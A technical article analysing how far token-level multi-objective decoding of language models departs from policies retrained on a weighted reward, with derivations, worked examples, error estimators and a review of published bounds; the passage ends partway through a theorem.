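# How far token-level multi-objective decoding departs from policies retrained on the weighted reward

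## The four policies being compared

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response is the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, called a policy in reinforcement learning. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually adjust the policy so its responses earn a high reward, which is a score for some quality such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. The score commonly comes from a second model trained to predict human judgements.

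These qualities often conflict, and people differ in the balance they want. A developer can train a new model for every balance, but the amount of training grows with the number of balances on offer. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed multi-objective decoding (MOD) to reduce this training. MOD trains one model per quality and mixes the models' next-token predictions during generation, with weights that the user can change from one request to the next. It aims to match the policy that training on the weighted reward would give. Mixing token by token only approximates that policy, and the discrepancy is hard to measure because nobody can run the target policy. Experimenters instead compare MOD with substitutes for the target, which have their own errors.

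### The regularised objective and its optimum

Developers rarely train on reward alone. They add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model from which alignment training starts. For a prompt x, a response y and a reward r, the regularised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β, the KL penalty strength, works as an exchange rate: each unit of divergence has to bring in at least β units of reward to be worth having. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe what goes wrong at either end. With a large β the model barely leaves the reference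 policy, and with a small one it overfits the reward and loses coherence.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by an exponential in the reward, and divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses. An extra β of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit the result to earlier work and give a full derivation. They put the reward and the penalty under one expectation and absorb the exponential into the reference policy. After rearrangement this leaves

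$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. The formula is now standard; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it as the key idea behind Rafailov and colleagues' method.

Solving the same formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Given π_ref and β, the optimal policy's probabilities therefore determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This is why it may be possible to combine rewards by combining policies, without access to the reward models.

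### Why the target is a geometric mean

Take several rewards r_i with preference weights w_i, and let π_i be the specialist for r_i, a policy trained on that reward only. The weighted reward is the sum of the w_i r_i. Its optimum follows in three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi^*_w(y|x) &\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big) \\
&\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{w_i} \\
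&= \prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line applies the closed form to the weighted reward. The second replaces each exponentiated reward with the ratio of the specialist's probability to the reference policy's, dropping constants that depend only on the prompt. In the third, the reference policy cancels because the weights sum to one, leaving the weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities for whole responses, up to normalisation.

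For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The first specialist gives them probabilities 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32, and the second gives 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32. With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.32, which normalise to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The third response, a compromise that neither specialist ranked first, gets half the probability, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 0.32.

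The derivation rests on four conditions, and it is worth seeing what each of them does.

- **The specialists are optimal for their own rewards.** Otherwise the ratio π_i/π_ref encodes some other reward. No trained model meets this condition exactly.
- **They share one β.** If specialist i had strength β_i and the target has β, the correct exponent is w_i β_i/β, and a power of the reference policy generally stays in the product.
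- **They share one reference policy.** With different starting models the product is still an optimum, but the penalty then measures distance from the geometric mean of those starting models.
- **The weights add up to one.** If they do not, the reference policy again fails to cancel. The weights need not all be positive, and Shi and colleagues also try pairs such as (2, −1).

Mixing the reference policy with a single specialist is a special case, because the reference policy is the optimum for a reward of zero. Liu and colleagues use this mixture to change the penalty strength after training. A weight of λ on the specialist and 1 − λ on the reference gives the optimum for strength β/λ.

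### Four ways to combine the specialists' goals

The **sequence-level mixture** is the normalised geometric mean just derived, computed from the available specialists. If they satisfy the conditions, it is the exact optimum for the weighted reward. It is hard to compute because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^44 responses of ten tokens, and real responses are far longer.

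The **token-level mixture** applies the same recipe to one token at a time:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) = \frac{\prod_i \pi_i(y_t|x,y_{<t})^{w_i}}{Z(x,y_{<t})}$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens already written. The normalising sum now runs over the vocabulary only, so it is cheap. The computation is simple as well. A language model's last step produces one raw score per token, the logit, and a softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. A geometric mean of probabilities is an arithmetic mean of their logarithms, and so, as Liu and colleagues prove for the two-model case, one only has to take the weighted sum of the models' logits and apply a single softmax to it. The difference from the sequence-level mixture lies in the normalisation. The sequence-level mixture divides by one constant per prompt, while the token-level mixture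 divides at every step by a number that depends on the text so far, and this is the source of the token-level error.

Shi and colleagues write MOD as a greedy rule that picks the token with the highest mixed score, whereas Liu and colleagues sample tokens from the mixed distribution. Both start from the same token-level mixture. But greedy decoding produces only one response per prompt, so its output cannot be compared with the optimum as a distribution.

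A **retrained policy** is what MOD is supposed to replace: a model trained directly on the weighted reward for one fixed set of weights. There are two common ways to get one. Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) has the model generate responses, scores them with all the reward models, and updates the parameters on the weighted score minus the KL penalty, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced an alternative without reinforcement learning, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It learns from pairs of responses in which a labeller preferred y⁺ to y⁻ on one objective, k. For each pair the loss is

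$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{w_k}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right] - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i \neq k} w_i \left[ r_i(x,y^+) - r_i(x,y^-) \right] \right)$$

with σ the logistic function. The first bracket, times β, is the difference in weighted reward that the policy implies for the two responses. Subtracting what the other objectives contribute and dividing by w_k leaves the difference on objective k alone, and the loss is small when that difference agrees with the labeller. Zhou and colleagues show that MODPO has the same optimal solution as MORLHF. It is cheaper to train: 4.0 GPU hours per model against 13.8 on their safety task, and 9.4 against 34.0 on long answers to questions.

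A **rewarded soup** is a single network whose parameters are weighted averages of the specialists' parameters. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tune one specialist per reward from a shared starting point. They either set the averaging coefficients equal to the preference weights or choose them by testing on held-out prompts. Because a network's output is not linear in its parameters, a soup generally differs from both mixtures. Shi and colleagues point out an exception: if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters also averages their logits, so the soup is the token-level mixture.

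The four differ a good deal in cost. For M objectives and K different sets of weights:

| Policy | Models to train | Models to run per token | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level mixture | M | no feasible exact computation | a sum over all responses |
| Token-level mixture (MOD) | M | M | a shared tokenizer |
| Retrained policy | K | 1 | rewards or preference pairs for every objective |
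| Rewarded soup | M | 1 | same architecture and starting point |

With two objectives and weights in steps of a tenth, K is 11, and two of the eleven models are the specialists. With three objectives, K rises to 66. MOD avoids training the other models but needs more time and memory when generating text. According to Liu and colleagues, combining two models doubles both decoding time and memory. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory by storing the specialists as small add-on modules (low-rank adapters) to one shared model.

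### How to read a reward frontier

Most of the evidence comes as plots of rewards. An experimenter picks a set of weights, has each method answer the test prompts, scores the answers with the reward models, and plots each method's average scores as a point, with one axis per reward. Repeating this over many weights traces a curve called the reward frontier. Shi and colleagues use the eleven weightings just mentioned and 2,000 test prompts on their summarisation task, and 200 prompts on their safety task. The scores come from publicly available reward models. If these are the same models that supplied the training reward, that helps in measuring how well MOD approximates its target, because the target is defined by that reward and not by what people ultimately want.

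One point dominates another if it is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. If every point on one frontier is dominated by a point on the other, the second frontier is better. Frontiers often cross, though, and then a common summary is the hypervolume, which is an area when there are two rewards. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the frontier and an ideal point beyond it, so lower is better. The opposite convention measures the area between the frontier and a poor point below it, so higher is better. Both areas depend on the chosen point and the scale of the rewards, so hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable.

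Two methods can have the same frontier and still yield different policies for the same weights. For example, MOD at equal weights might reach the same rewards as retraining at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The curves would overlap on the plot, but a user who asked for an even balance would not get the balance that retraining would give. Detecting this requires comparing the methods at each weight setting.

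### Two shortfalls behind every observed gap

The rearranged objective of Rafailov and colleagues supplies the accounting that any comparison with a retrained policy needs. A policy's shortfall is the amount by which its regularised objective, computed with the weighted reward, lies below the best attainable value. It equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimum, and Shi and colleagues use the same identity in their own analysis. Subtracting one shortfall from the other gives

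$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{retrained}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}} \,\|\, \pi^*_w) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{retrained}} \,\|\, \pi^*_w)$$

An experiment can measure the gap on the left side. The approximation question concerns the first term on the right, which can't be calculated from the gap without knowing the second. Suppose β is 0.1, and the token-level mixture is 3 units of divergence from the optimum while the retrained policy is 5. Their shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.5, so the token-level mixture scores 0.2 higher than the retrained policy but still falls 0.3 short of the optimum. A gap of zero means only that the two shortfalls are equal.

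The second shortfall is not zero in practice. MORLHF and MODPO have the same optimum, so their frontiers would coincide if both methods reached it, but Zhou and colleagues find different frontiers. Rame and colleagues note more generally that the true frontier is unknown in real applications and can be defined only relative to a training procedure. Better data or a better algorithm could push it outward.

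The token-level mixture's own shortfall has two sources, which separate exactly:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}} \,\|\, \pi^*_w) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{seq}}) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{tok}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}(y|x)}{\pi^*_w(y|x)}\right]$$

Here π_seq is the sequence-level mixture of the actual specialists. The first term is the token-level error, scaled by β. The second term comes from the specialists' flaws and would be zero if they were optimal. It can be negative, in which case those flaws offset part of the token-level error. The specialists' flaws are probably related to the retrained policy's, because Shi and colleagues train their MORLHF and MODPO baselines with the same settings as the specialists. Stopping training too early, for example, would weaken both the specialists and the retrained policy.

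Reward frontiers leave out the KL penalty. The difference in average weighted reward between a retrained policy and the token-level mixture is the difference in J plus β times the difference in their divergences from the reference policy. A policy can therefore score higher by moving further from the reference, and on a plot of rewards it can even beat the policy that maximizes J. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by also plotting each reward against the KL divergence when they compare MODPO with MORLHF. Shi and colleagues say they could not do the same for MOD because it does not yield a sampling policy, and they instead print sample responses to suggest that the output stays close to the reference. This obstacle comes from the greedy rule. Anyone who samples from the token-level mixture instead can compute the probability of each response from the mixed logits, and use it to compute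 the divergence. Without that measurement, their frontiers don't show how far MOD moved from the reference to obtain its rewards.

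## Where the token-level error comes from and how to compute it

The token-level error depends only on the specialists' next-token probabilities, so anyone who can run the specialists can study it without reward models or a retrained policy. The formulas below follow from the definitions of the two mixtures.

### The factor that token-by-token mixing leaves out

Let z_t be the number by which the token-level mixture divides at step t:

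$$z_t = \sum_{v} \prod_i \pi_i(v|x,y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

The sum z_t runs over the whole vocabulary, including the token that ends the response. If the weights are positive and add up to one, z_t is at most 1, because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the matching arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means of the specialists' probabilities sum to one. It equals 1 when the specialists give identical next-token probabilities and falls towards 0 as their probabilities concentrate on different tokens. For two equally weighted specialists and two possible tokens, z_t is 0.98 when the probabilities are 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6, and 0.6 when they are 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9. For two specialists, −log z_t is a multiple of the Rényi divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

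Sampling exactly from the sequence-level mixture requires more than this. The probability it gives to a next token is the total probability of all the responses that begin with the text so far and that token. Let a(y_{≤t}) be the sum, over every possible continuation c of the text y_{≤t}, of the weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities for c. For a finished response, a is 1. The exact next-token rule is then

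$$\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{tok}}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \; a(y_{\le t}), \qquad a(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}}\Big[\prod_{s>t} z_s \,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\Big]$$

The factor a is the average, over continuations sampled from the token-level mixture, of the product of the remaining z's. It measures how much the specialists are expected to agree on the rest of the text. The token-level rule drops this factor, so it gives too much probability to tokens whose continuations the specialists disagree on and too little to tokens whose continuations they agree on. If a is the same for all candidate tokens, it cancels and the rule is exact at that step.

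The same correction appeared earlier in a robot control paper, *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018). Its policies maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. Each task has a Q-function, which gives the expected total of future reward and bonus after each action. Averaging the Q-functions of several tasks produces the counterpart of the token-level mixture. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) had already used such averages and bounded the resulting loss. Hunt and colleagues prove that the exact Q-function for the weighted reward is the average minus a correction, which they compute recursively from the policies' disagreement at all later steps. In text generation, each token fully determines the next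 state and later rewards are not discounted, so their correction becomes −β log a.

Hunt and colleagues tested the combination with and without the correction on two tasks that share an 8 × 8 grid. In one corner, each task gives a reward of 1, but on different squares. In another corner, both tasks give 0.75 on the same squares. With equal weights, the shared corner is the better destination because its squares have a weighted reward of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a square that gives 1 on only one task. However, each specialist heads for the corner with rewards of 1, and the two agree on most moves until they get there. The uncorrected combination performs poorly, while the corrected one goes to the shared corner. Hunt and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged walker. But they had to train an additional network to predict the correction for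 every setting of the weights, and they expect this to get harder with more than two policies.

### An exact formula for the error

By the definition of the token-level mixture, the geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities for a token equals z_t times the token-level probability. Multiplying this over all the tokens of a response y gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i} = \pi_{\mathrm{tok}}(y|x)\, e^{S(y)}, \qquad S(y) = \sum_t \log z_t$$

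Now sum both sides over all possible responses. The left side becomes the normalising constant of the sequence-level mixture, and the right side becomes the average of exp S over responses sampled from the token-level mixture. Dividing by this constant gives the sequence-level mixture itself, so for every response

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}(y|x)} = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{S}\big] - S(y)$$

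and averaging over the token-level mixture once more gives the token-level error:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{seq}}) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{S}\big] - \mathbb{E}[S]$$

All expectations are for a single prompt and under the token-level mixture. The resulting divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms.

The error is zero exactly when S is the same for every response that the mixture can produce. Disagreement between the specialists causes error only when it depends on what the model has already written. For instance, z_1 depends only on the prompt, so it enters every response's S equally and cancels, however strongly the specialists disagree about the first token. A one-token response therefore has no token-level error.

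Since S is never positive, log E[exp S] is never positive, and the error is at most E[−S], the average accumulated disagreement. This bound can be very loose because it includes disagreement that is the same for every response, which adds nothing to the error. When S varies little between responses, expanding the logarithm gives an error of about half the variance of S. The exact error formula also holds for weights such as (2, −1), if the sums are finite, but z_t is then at least 1, so S is never negative and the upper bound fails.

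If the specialists are optimal, the token-level mixture falls short of the optimal regularised objective by β times this error. When each reward equals β log(π_i/π_ref), the mixture attains exactly βE[S] and the optimum is β log E[exp S]. Adding a constant to the rewards for a prompt shifts both values equally, so the gap stays the same. If the specialists are imperfect, the shortfall also includes the second term given in the previous section, which cannot be estimated from S.

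In statistics, exp S is an importance weight, the factor that reweights a sample from one distribution so that it represents another. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies such weights to combinations of language models, building up the weight token by token. It proves that sampling from the token-level mixture minimises the variance of each update, which then multiplies the weight by z_t. The token-level mixture is therefore the best sampler that takes only the next step into account, and the error comes from later steps. The paper's method also duplicates promising partial responses and discards others to bring the samples closer to the sequence-level mixture.

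### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose every response has two tokens, where the first is g or s and the second is x or y. The reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25, β is 1, and the two specialists have equal weights. Both specialists give g and s a probability of 0.5 each. After g, one specialist gives x and y probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. After s, both give 0.9 and 0.1.

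| Response | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Geometric mean | Sequence-level mixture | Token-level mixture | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | −0.511 |
| g y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | −0.511 |
| s x | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5625 | 0.45 | 0 |
| s y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0 |

The geometric means add up to 0.8, and dividing by this sum gives the sequence-level mixture. This mixture gives g probability 0.375, while the token-level mixture gives it 0.5. The difference comes from the factor a, which is 0.6 after g and 1 after s, so the sequence-level probability of g is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. Once the first token is fixed, the two mixtures give the same probabilities for the second, so the whole error arises at the first token, even though the specialists agree completely on it.

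By the formula, log E[exp S] is log 0.8, or −0.223, and E[S] is −0.255, so the error is 0.032 nats. Half the variance of S is 0.033, very close to the error, while the upper bound of 0.255 is almost eight times the error. If the specialists disagreed after s just as they do after g, the upper bound would double to 0.511, but the error would be zero because S would be the same for every response.

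Setting each specialist's reward to log(π_i/π_ref) makes the specialists exactly optimal. The upper half of the next table gives the averages for the uniform reference policy. The lower half uses the same specialists and the same two mixtures, but its reference policy chooses g with probability 0.1 and s with probability 0.9, with x and y equally likely after either. The rewards change with the reference policy, so the specialists remain optimal.

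| | Sequence-level mixture | Token-level mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform reference** | | |
| Mean weighted reward | 0.038 | −0.071 |
| KL from the reference | 0.262 | 0.184 |
| Regularised objective | −0.223 | −0.255 |
| **Reference that rarely chooses g** | | |
| Mean weighted reward | 0.275 | 0.439 |
| KL from the reference | 0.498 | 0.695 |
| Regularised objective | −0.223 | −0.255 |

In both cases the token-level mixture scores 0.032 below the optimum on reward minus penalty. With the uniform reference, its reward is 0.110 lower, but it also stays closer to the reference, which lowers the penalty by 0.078. With the other reference, its reward is 0.165 higher, but the penalty rises by slightly more. Comparing rewards alone would overstate the loss more than threefold in the first case and make the mixture look better than the optimum in the second.

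### Estimating the error during ordinary sampling

A system that samples from the token-level mixture already computes almost everything it needs for S. Let h_i be the list of specialist i's logits at a given step, and let LSE be the function that exponentiates the entries of such a list, adds them up and takes the logarithm. Then

$$\log z_t = \mathrm{LSE}\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i\Big) - \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{LSE}(h_i)$$

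The program adds this number to a running total at each token and stores the total when the response ends. The additional computation is tiny compared with running the specialists. For N responses to the same prompt, with totals S_1 to S_N, the estimated error is

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{S_n}\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n S_n$$

The estimate must be computed from several responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Some prompts produce more disagreement than others, and pooling their responses would count this harmless difference as error. Using S also requires the system to sample from the unaltered token-level mixture. If the system uses a different temperature, S must be replaced by the logarithm of the specialists' geometric mean for the response minus the logarithm of the probability with which the system sampled it. The same formula then gives the divergence of the altered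 policy from the sequence-level mixture.

The estimate can fail because a few rare responses can dominate the average of exp S. Suppose S is −30 for nearly all responses but −10 for one in 10,000, on which the specialists agree much better. These rare responses contribute almost all of E[exp S], and the sequence-level mixture would give them nearly all its probability. The true error is 10.8 nats, but a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case S looks constant and the estimate is zero. Half the variance of S is also far too low, at 0.02 even when computed exactly, because that approximation works when S varies little.

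Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under conditions that often hold, the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. Here that divergence is KL(π_seq ‖ π_tok), which is the error with its two arguments swapped. When S is roughly normally distributed, the two divergences are equal, so an error of 2 nats requires about 7 responses per prompt and an error of 10 nats about 22,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem leaves a margin that widens with the spread of S. According to their proof, the hardest quantity to estimate is the average weight, which the error formula requires. With too few samples, the estimated average is likely to be well below the true one, which makes the estimated error too small as well. Chatterjee and Diaconis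 also warn against using the variance of the sampled weights as a check, because a sample that lacks the rare large weights will usually have a small variance too.

The same problem arises in measurements of free energy, where physicists average the exponential of minus the work done in repeated experiments. The average work equals the free-energy difference plus the dissipated work (*Reweighted Jarzynski sampling*, 2021). Replacing work with −S, in suitable units, gives the formula for the token-level error, and the error corresponds to the dissipated work. Jarzynski explains in *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* that these exponential averages converge poorly because rare experiments dominate them.

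The plain average of S is much more reliable because taking logarithms reduces the influence of rare, large weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) makes this point about importance sampling in general. So E[−S] is usually a dependable upper bound even where the estimate of the error is not. The estimate is too low on average, since the logarithm of a sample average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. Reporting both numbers therefore gives a range for the error. If they are close together or both small, the range is precise enough for most purposes. If the estimate is near zero and the bound is 30 nats, we cannot tell from the sample whether the disagreement is spread evenly across responses or the sample missed a rare kind of response.

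### Length, weights and penalty strength

Because S adds up one term per token, longer responses allow larger errors. If the disagreement varied independently across steps, both the variance of S and the error would grow in proportion to length. In real text, an early choice can affect everything after it, so the error can grow faster.

Consider two openings, each with probability 0.5 under the token-level mixture. After one, the specialists agree fully, and after the other, log z_t is −0.01 at every later step. This is a mild disagreement, about what results when one specialist gives two words probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 and the other reverses them. The error is 0.0012 nats with 10 further tokens, 0.12 with 100, and 4.3 with 1,000. Now suppose instead that log z_t is −0.01 or 0 with equal probability at each step, independently of earlier steps. The average total disagreement over 1,000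 tokens is still 5 nats, but the error is only 0.0125, because the two values occur nearly equally often in such a long response. The error therefore depends on how long the effect of a single choice lasts, not only on the amount of disagreement per token.

Estimation also gets harder with length. *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (2011) notes that the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the size of the physical system. The number of responses needed would likewise grow exponentially with length if the error rose in proportion to length, but the error can rise more slowly. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of sampling random paths across an n × n grid, where the target is a uniform choice among all paths that go only up or right. The sampler builds a path one step at a time, flipping a coin between up and right until it reaches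 the far edge, after which the rest of the path is fixed. The required number of samples grows only with the square root of n, so the divergence grows only logarithmically. How fast the error grows for language models therefore has to be measured.

The effect of the preference weights is easier to predict. For two normal distributions with the same variance, Hunt and colleagues show that −log z_t is proportional to w(1 − w), where w is the weight on one of the policies. The same holds approximately for any two distributions that differ little. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the disagreement at each step is 36% of its value at equal weights. Since the error depends on the variance of S, it should fall to roughly the square of this, or 13%. In the two-token example, the error falls from 0.032 to 0.0034 nats, or to 11% of its value at equal weights. Errors should therefore be largest near the middle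 of a reward frontier and almost zero near its ends.

The KL penalty strength has an even larger effect. A large β keeps the specialists close to the reference policy and hence to each other. Then −log z_t is proportional to 1/β², so the variance of S, and therefore the error, is proportional to 1/β⁴. Doubling β cuts the error to about a sixteenth and the loss in the regularised objective to about an eighth. This scaling no longer holds for specialists that have moved far from the reference. In the extreme case of deterministic policies, Haarnoja and colleagues point out that two policies are infinitely far apart unless they are identical, and conclude that such policies are poorly suited to combination. A result obtained with lightly tuned specialists may therefore be weak evidence about heavily tuned ones, even on the same task.

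### Sampling and greedy decoding

Everything so far concerns a system that samples from the token-level mixture. Under the greedy rule of Shi and colleagues, z_t does not affect which token is chosen, because it is the same for all candidates at a given step. The normalising constant of the sequence-level mixture also has no effect on which response is most probable. Whether greedy decoding finds that response is a search problem, since choosing the best token at each step may not produce the best response overall. The same problem arises in greedy decoding from a single language model, where the token-level error is zero by definition.

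A small change to the two-token example shows how loosely the two problems are connected. If both specialists choose g with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the token-level error of the sampled mixture stays at 0.032 nats, but greedy decoding now starts with g. It ends with a response that has probability 0.19 under the sequence-level mixture, while "s x" has probability 0.55. With the uniform reference policy, the weighted reward is −0.49 for the greedy response and 0.57 for "s x". If the specialists instead choose g with probability 0.49, greedy decoding finds "s x", and the sampled mixture's error is again about 0.032 nats.

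A small token-level error therefore does not guarantee that greedy MOD finds a good response, and finding one is not evidence that the error is small. Logging z_t along the greedy response does not help much in estimating the error either, because it gives only one value of S, and the error depends on how S varies across responses.

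## What the published bounds cover

The error formula applies to specialists that a developer already has. A bound that needed less information could help a developer decide, before training anything, whether MOD will be accurate enough. In the paper that introduced MOD, Shi and colleagues prove four main theorems. One concerns rewarded soups. The other three concern the best single response, the choice of penalty and flaws in the specialists, and none of them bounds the token-level error. Bounds on that error come from work on robot control and apply to text with few changes.

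### The best single response

In Theorem 1, Shi and colleagues replace the regularised objective with the problem of finding the response with the highest reference probability among all those whose weighted reward reaches a threshold. They prove that, for some threshold, the solution is the response with the highest geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities. They assume optimal specialists, so this mean is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the weighted reward. They set the threshold to the weighted reward of the response with the highest mean. Any other response that reached this threshold with a higher reference probability would also have a higher geometric mean, which is a contradiction.

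This guarantee is weak because the threshold depends on which response scores highest. Suppose one response has reference probability 0.5 and reward 0, and another has reference probability 0.01 and reward 3β. Their scores are 0.5 and about 0.2, so the response with zero reward is selected and the theorem holds with a threshold of zero.

Finding the winning response would also require searching all possible responses. Shi and colleagues instead use greedy search, which they say works "without much performance loss". They give no proof or citation alongside this claim, so the support has to come from their experiments. Their appendix generalises the algorithm to beam search, which keeps the K best partial responses at each step. It scores a partial response by the geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities for it, which equals its token-level probability times the product of the z's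 up to that point. With K above 1, beam search therefore penalises text on which the specialists have already disagreed, but it doesn't account for later disagreement.

Greedy search always finds a policy's most probable response if that response has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens then has a conditional probability above one half and no other token can be more likely. This is not guaranteed at or below one half. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) constructs a policy for which greedy search gets the first token wrong, and possibly every later token too. Long responses rarely have a probability above one half, since even 100 tokens with probability 0.99 each give a response probability of only 0.37.

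For MOD, the response needs a probability above one half under the token-level mixture, because greedy search uses that mixture's probabilities. In the earlier two-token example, greedy search missed "s x", which had probability 0.55 under the sequence-level mixture but only 0.44 under the token-level mixture. So greedy MOD can fail even when the exact optimum puts more than half its probability on a single response.

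### Penalties that erase information

Shi and colleagues consider a family of penalties of the form

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[ f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right) \right]$$

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. They call f a barrier function if it has no finite slope at u = 0. The slope of u log u is log u + 1, which falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Under such a penalty, moving a little probability to a neglected response always pays, so an optimal specialist never rules out any response that the reference policy can produce. Total variation and the chi-squared divergence lack this property.

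Theorem 3 covers any rule that combines specialists using only their probabilities, the reference policy and the weights. If the penalty is not a barrier function, then for any such rule and any gap, however large, there are rewards for which the rule falls short of another policy by at least that gap. This holds for the weighted reward alone and for the reward minus the penalty. To motivate the theorem, Shi and colleagues give an example with no penalty and four responses:

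| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Equally weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 (or ½) | 0 (or ½) | 0 (or ½) |
| y₄ | ½ (or 0) | ½ (or 0) | ½ (or 0) |

Without a penalty, one specialist always answers y₁ and the other always answers y₂, whether the good compromise is y₄ or, with the values in brackets, y₃. A rule based only on the specialists therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. It can guarantee at most 0.25, by choosing y₃ and y₄ equally often, while the optimum is 0.5. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant multiplies this gap by the same constant.

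A KL penalty removes the ambiguity because each specialist then gives the better compromise a higher probability than the worse one. But with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.05, the better compromise is only about 1/20,000 as likely as a specialist's most likely response, and the worse one is about 1/22,000 as likely as the better one. Training on a limited number of responses is unlikely to estimate such small probabilities accurately, so the information MOD needs may be unreliable in practice even if it is present in theory.

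Theorem 3 applies to the token-level mixture, the sequence-level mixture and rewarded soups. Retraining is exempt because it uses the rewards directly. The theorem limits what any method can learn from the specialists alone, so the loss it describes would remain even if mixing over whole responses took little compute.

MOD drops the normalising constant, which is a further approximation for barrier penalties other than KL. Dropping it does not change which response ranks highest under KL, but it can under forward KL, for example, where the constant appears inside a sum, as Shi and colleagues show in their list of optimal policies. Theorem 1 still holds for the response that then ranks highest, but that response may not be the most probable one under the exact optimum.

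### Error inherited from imperfect specialists

Theorem 4 comes closest to a performance guarantee. Let p_i be the optimal specialist for reward r_i and π_i the one that training actually produced. Shi and colleagues make two assumptions for every prompt and every specialist:

- The log-probabilities log p_i(y|x) and log π_i(y|x) differ by at most L for every response y.
- The divergences KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) are at most C.

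They conclude that

$$V^* - V \le 2\, e^{C} L$$

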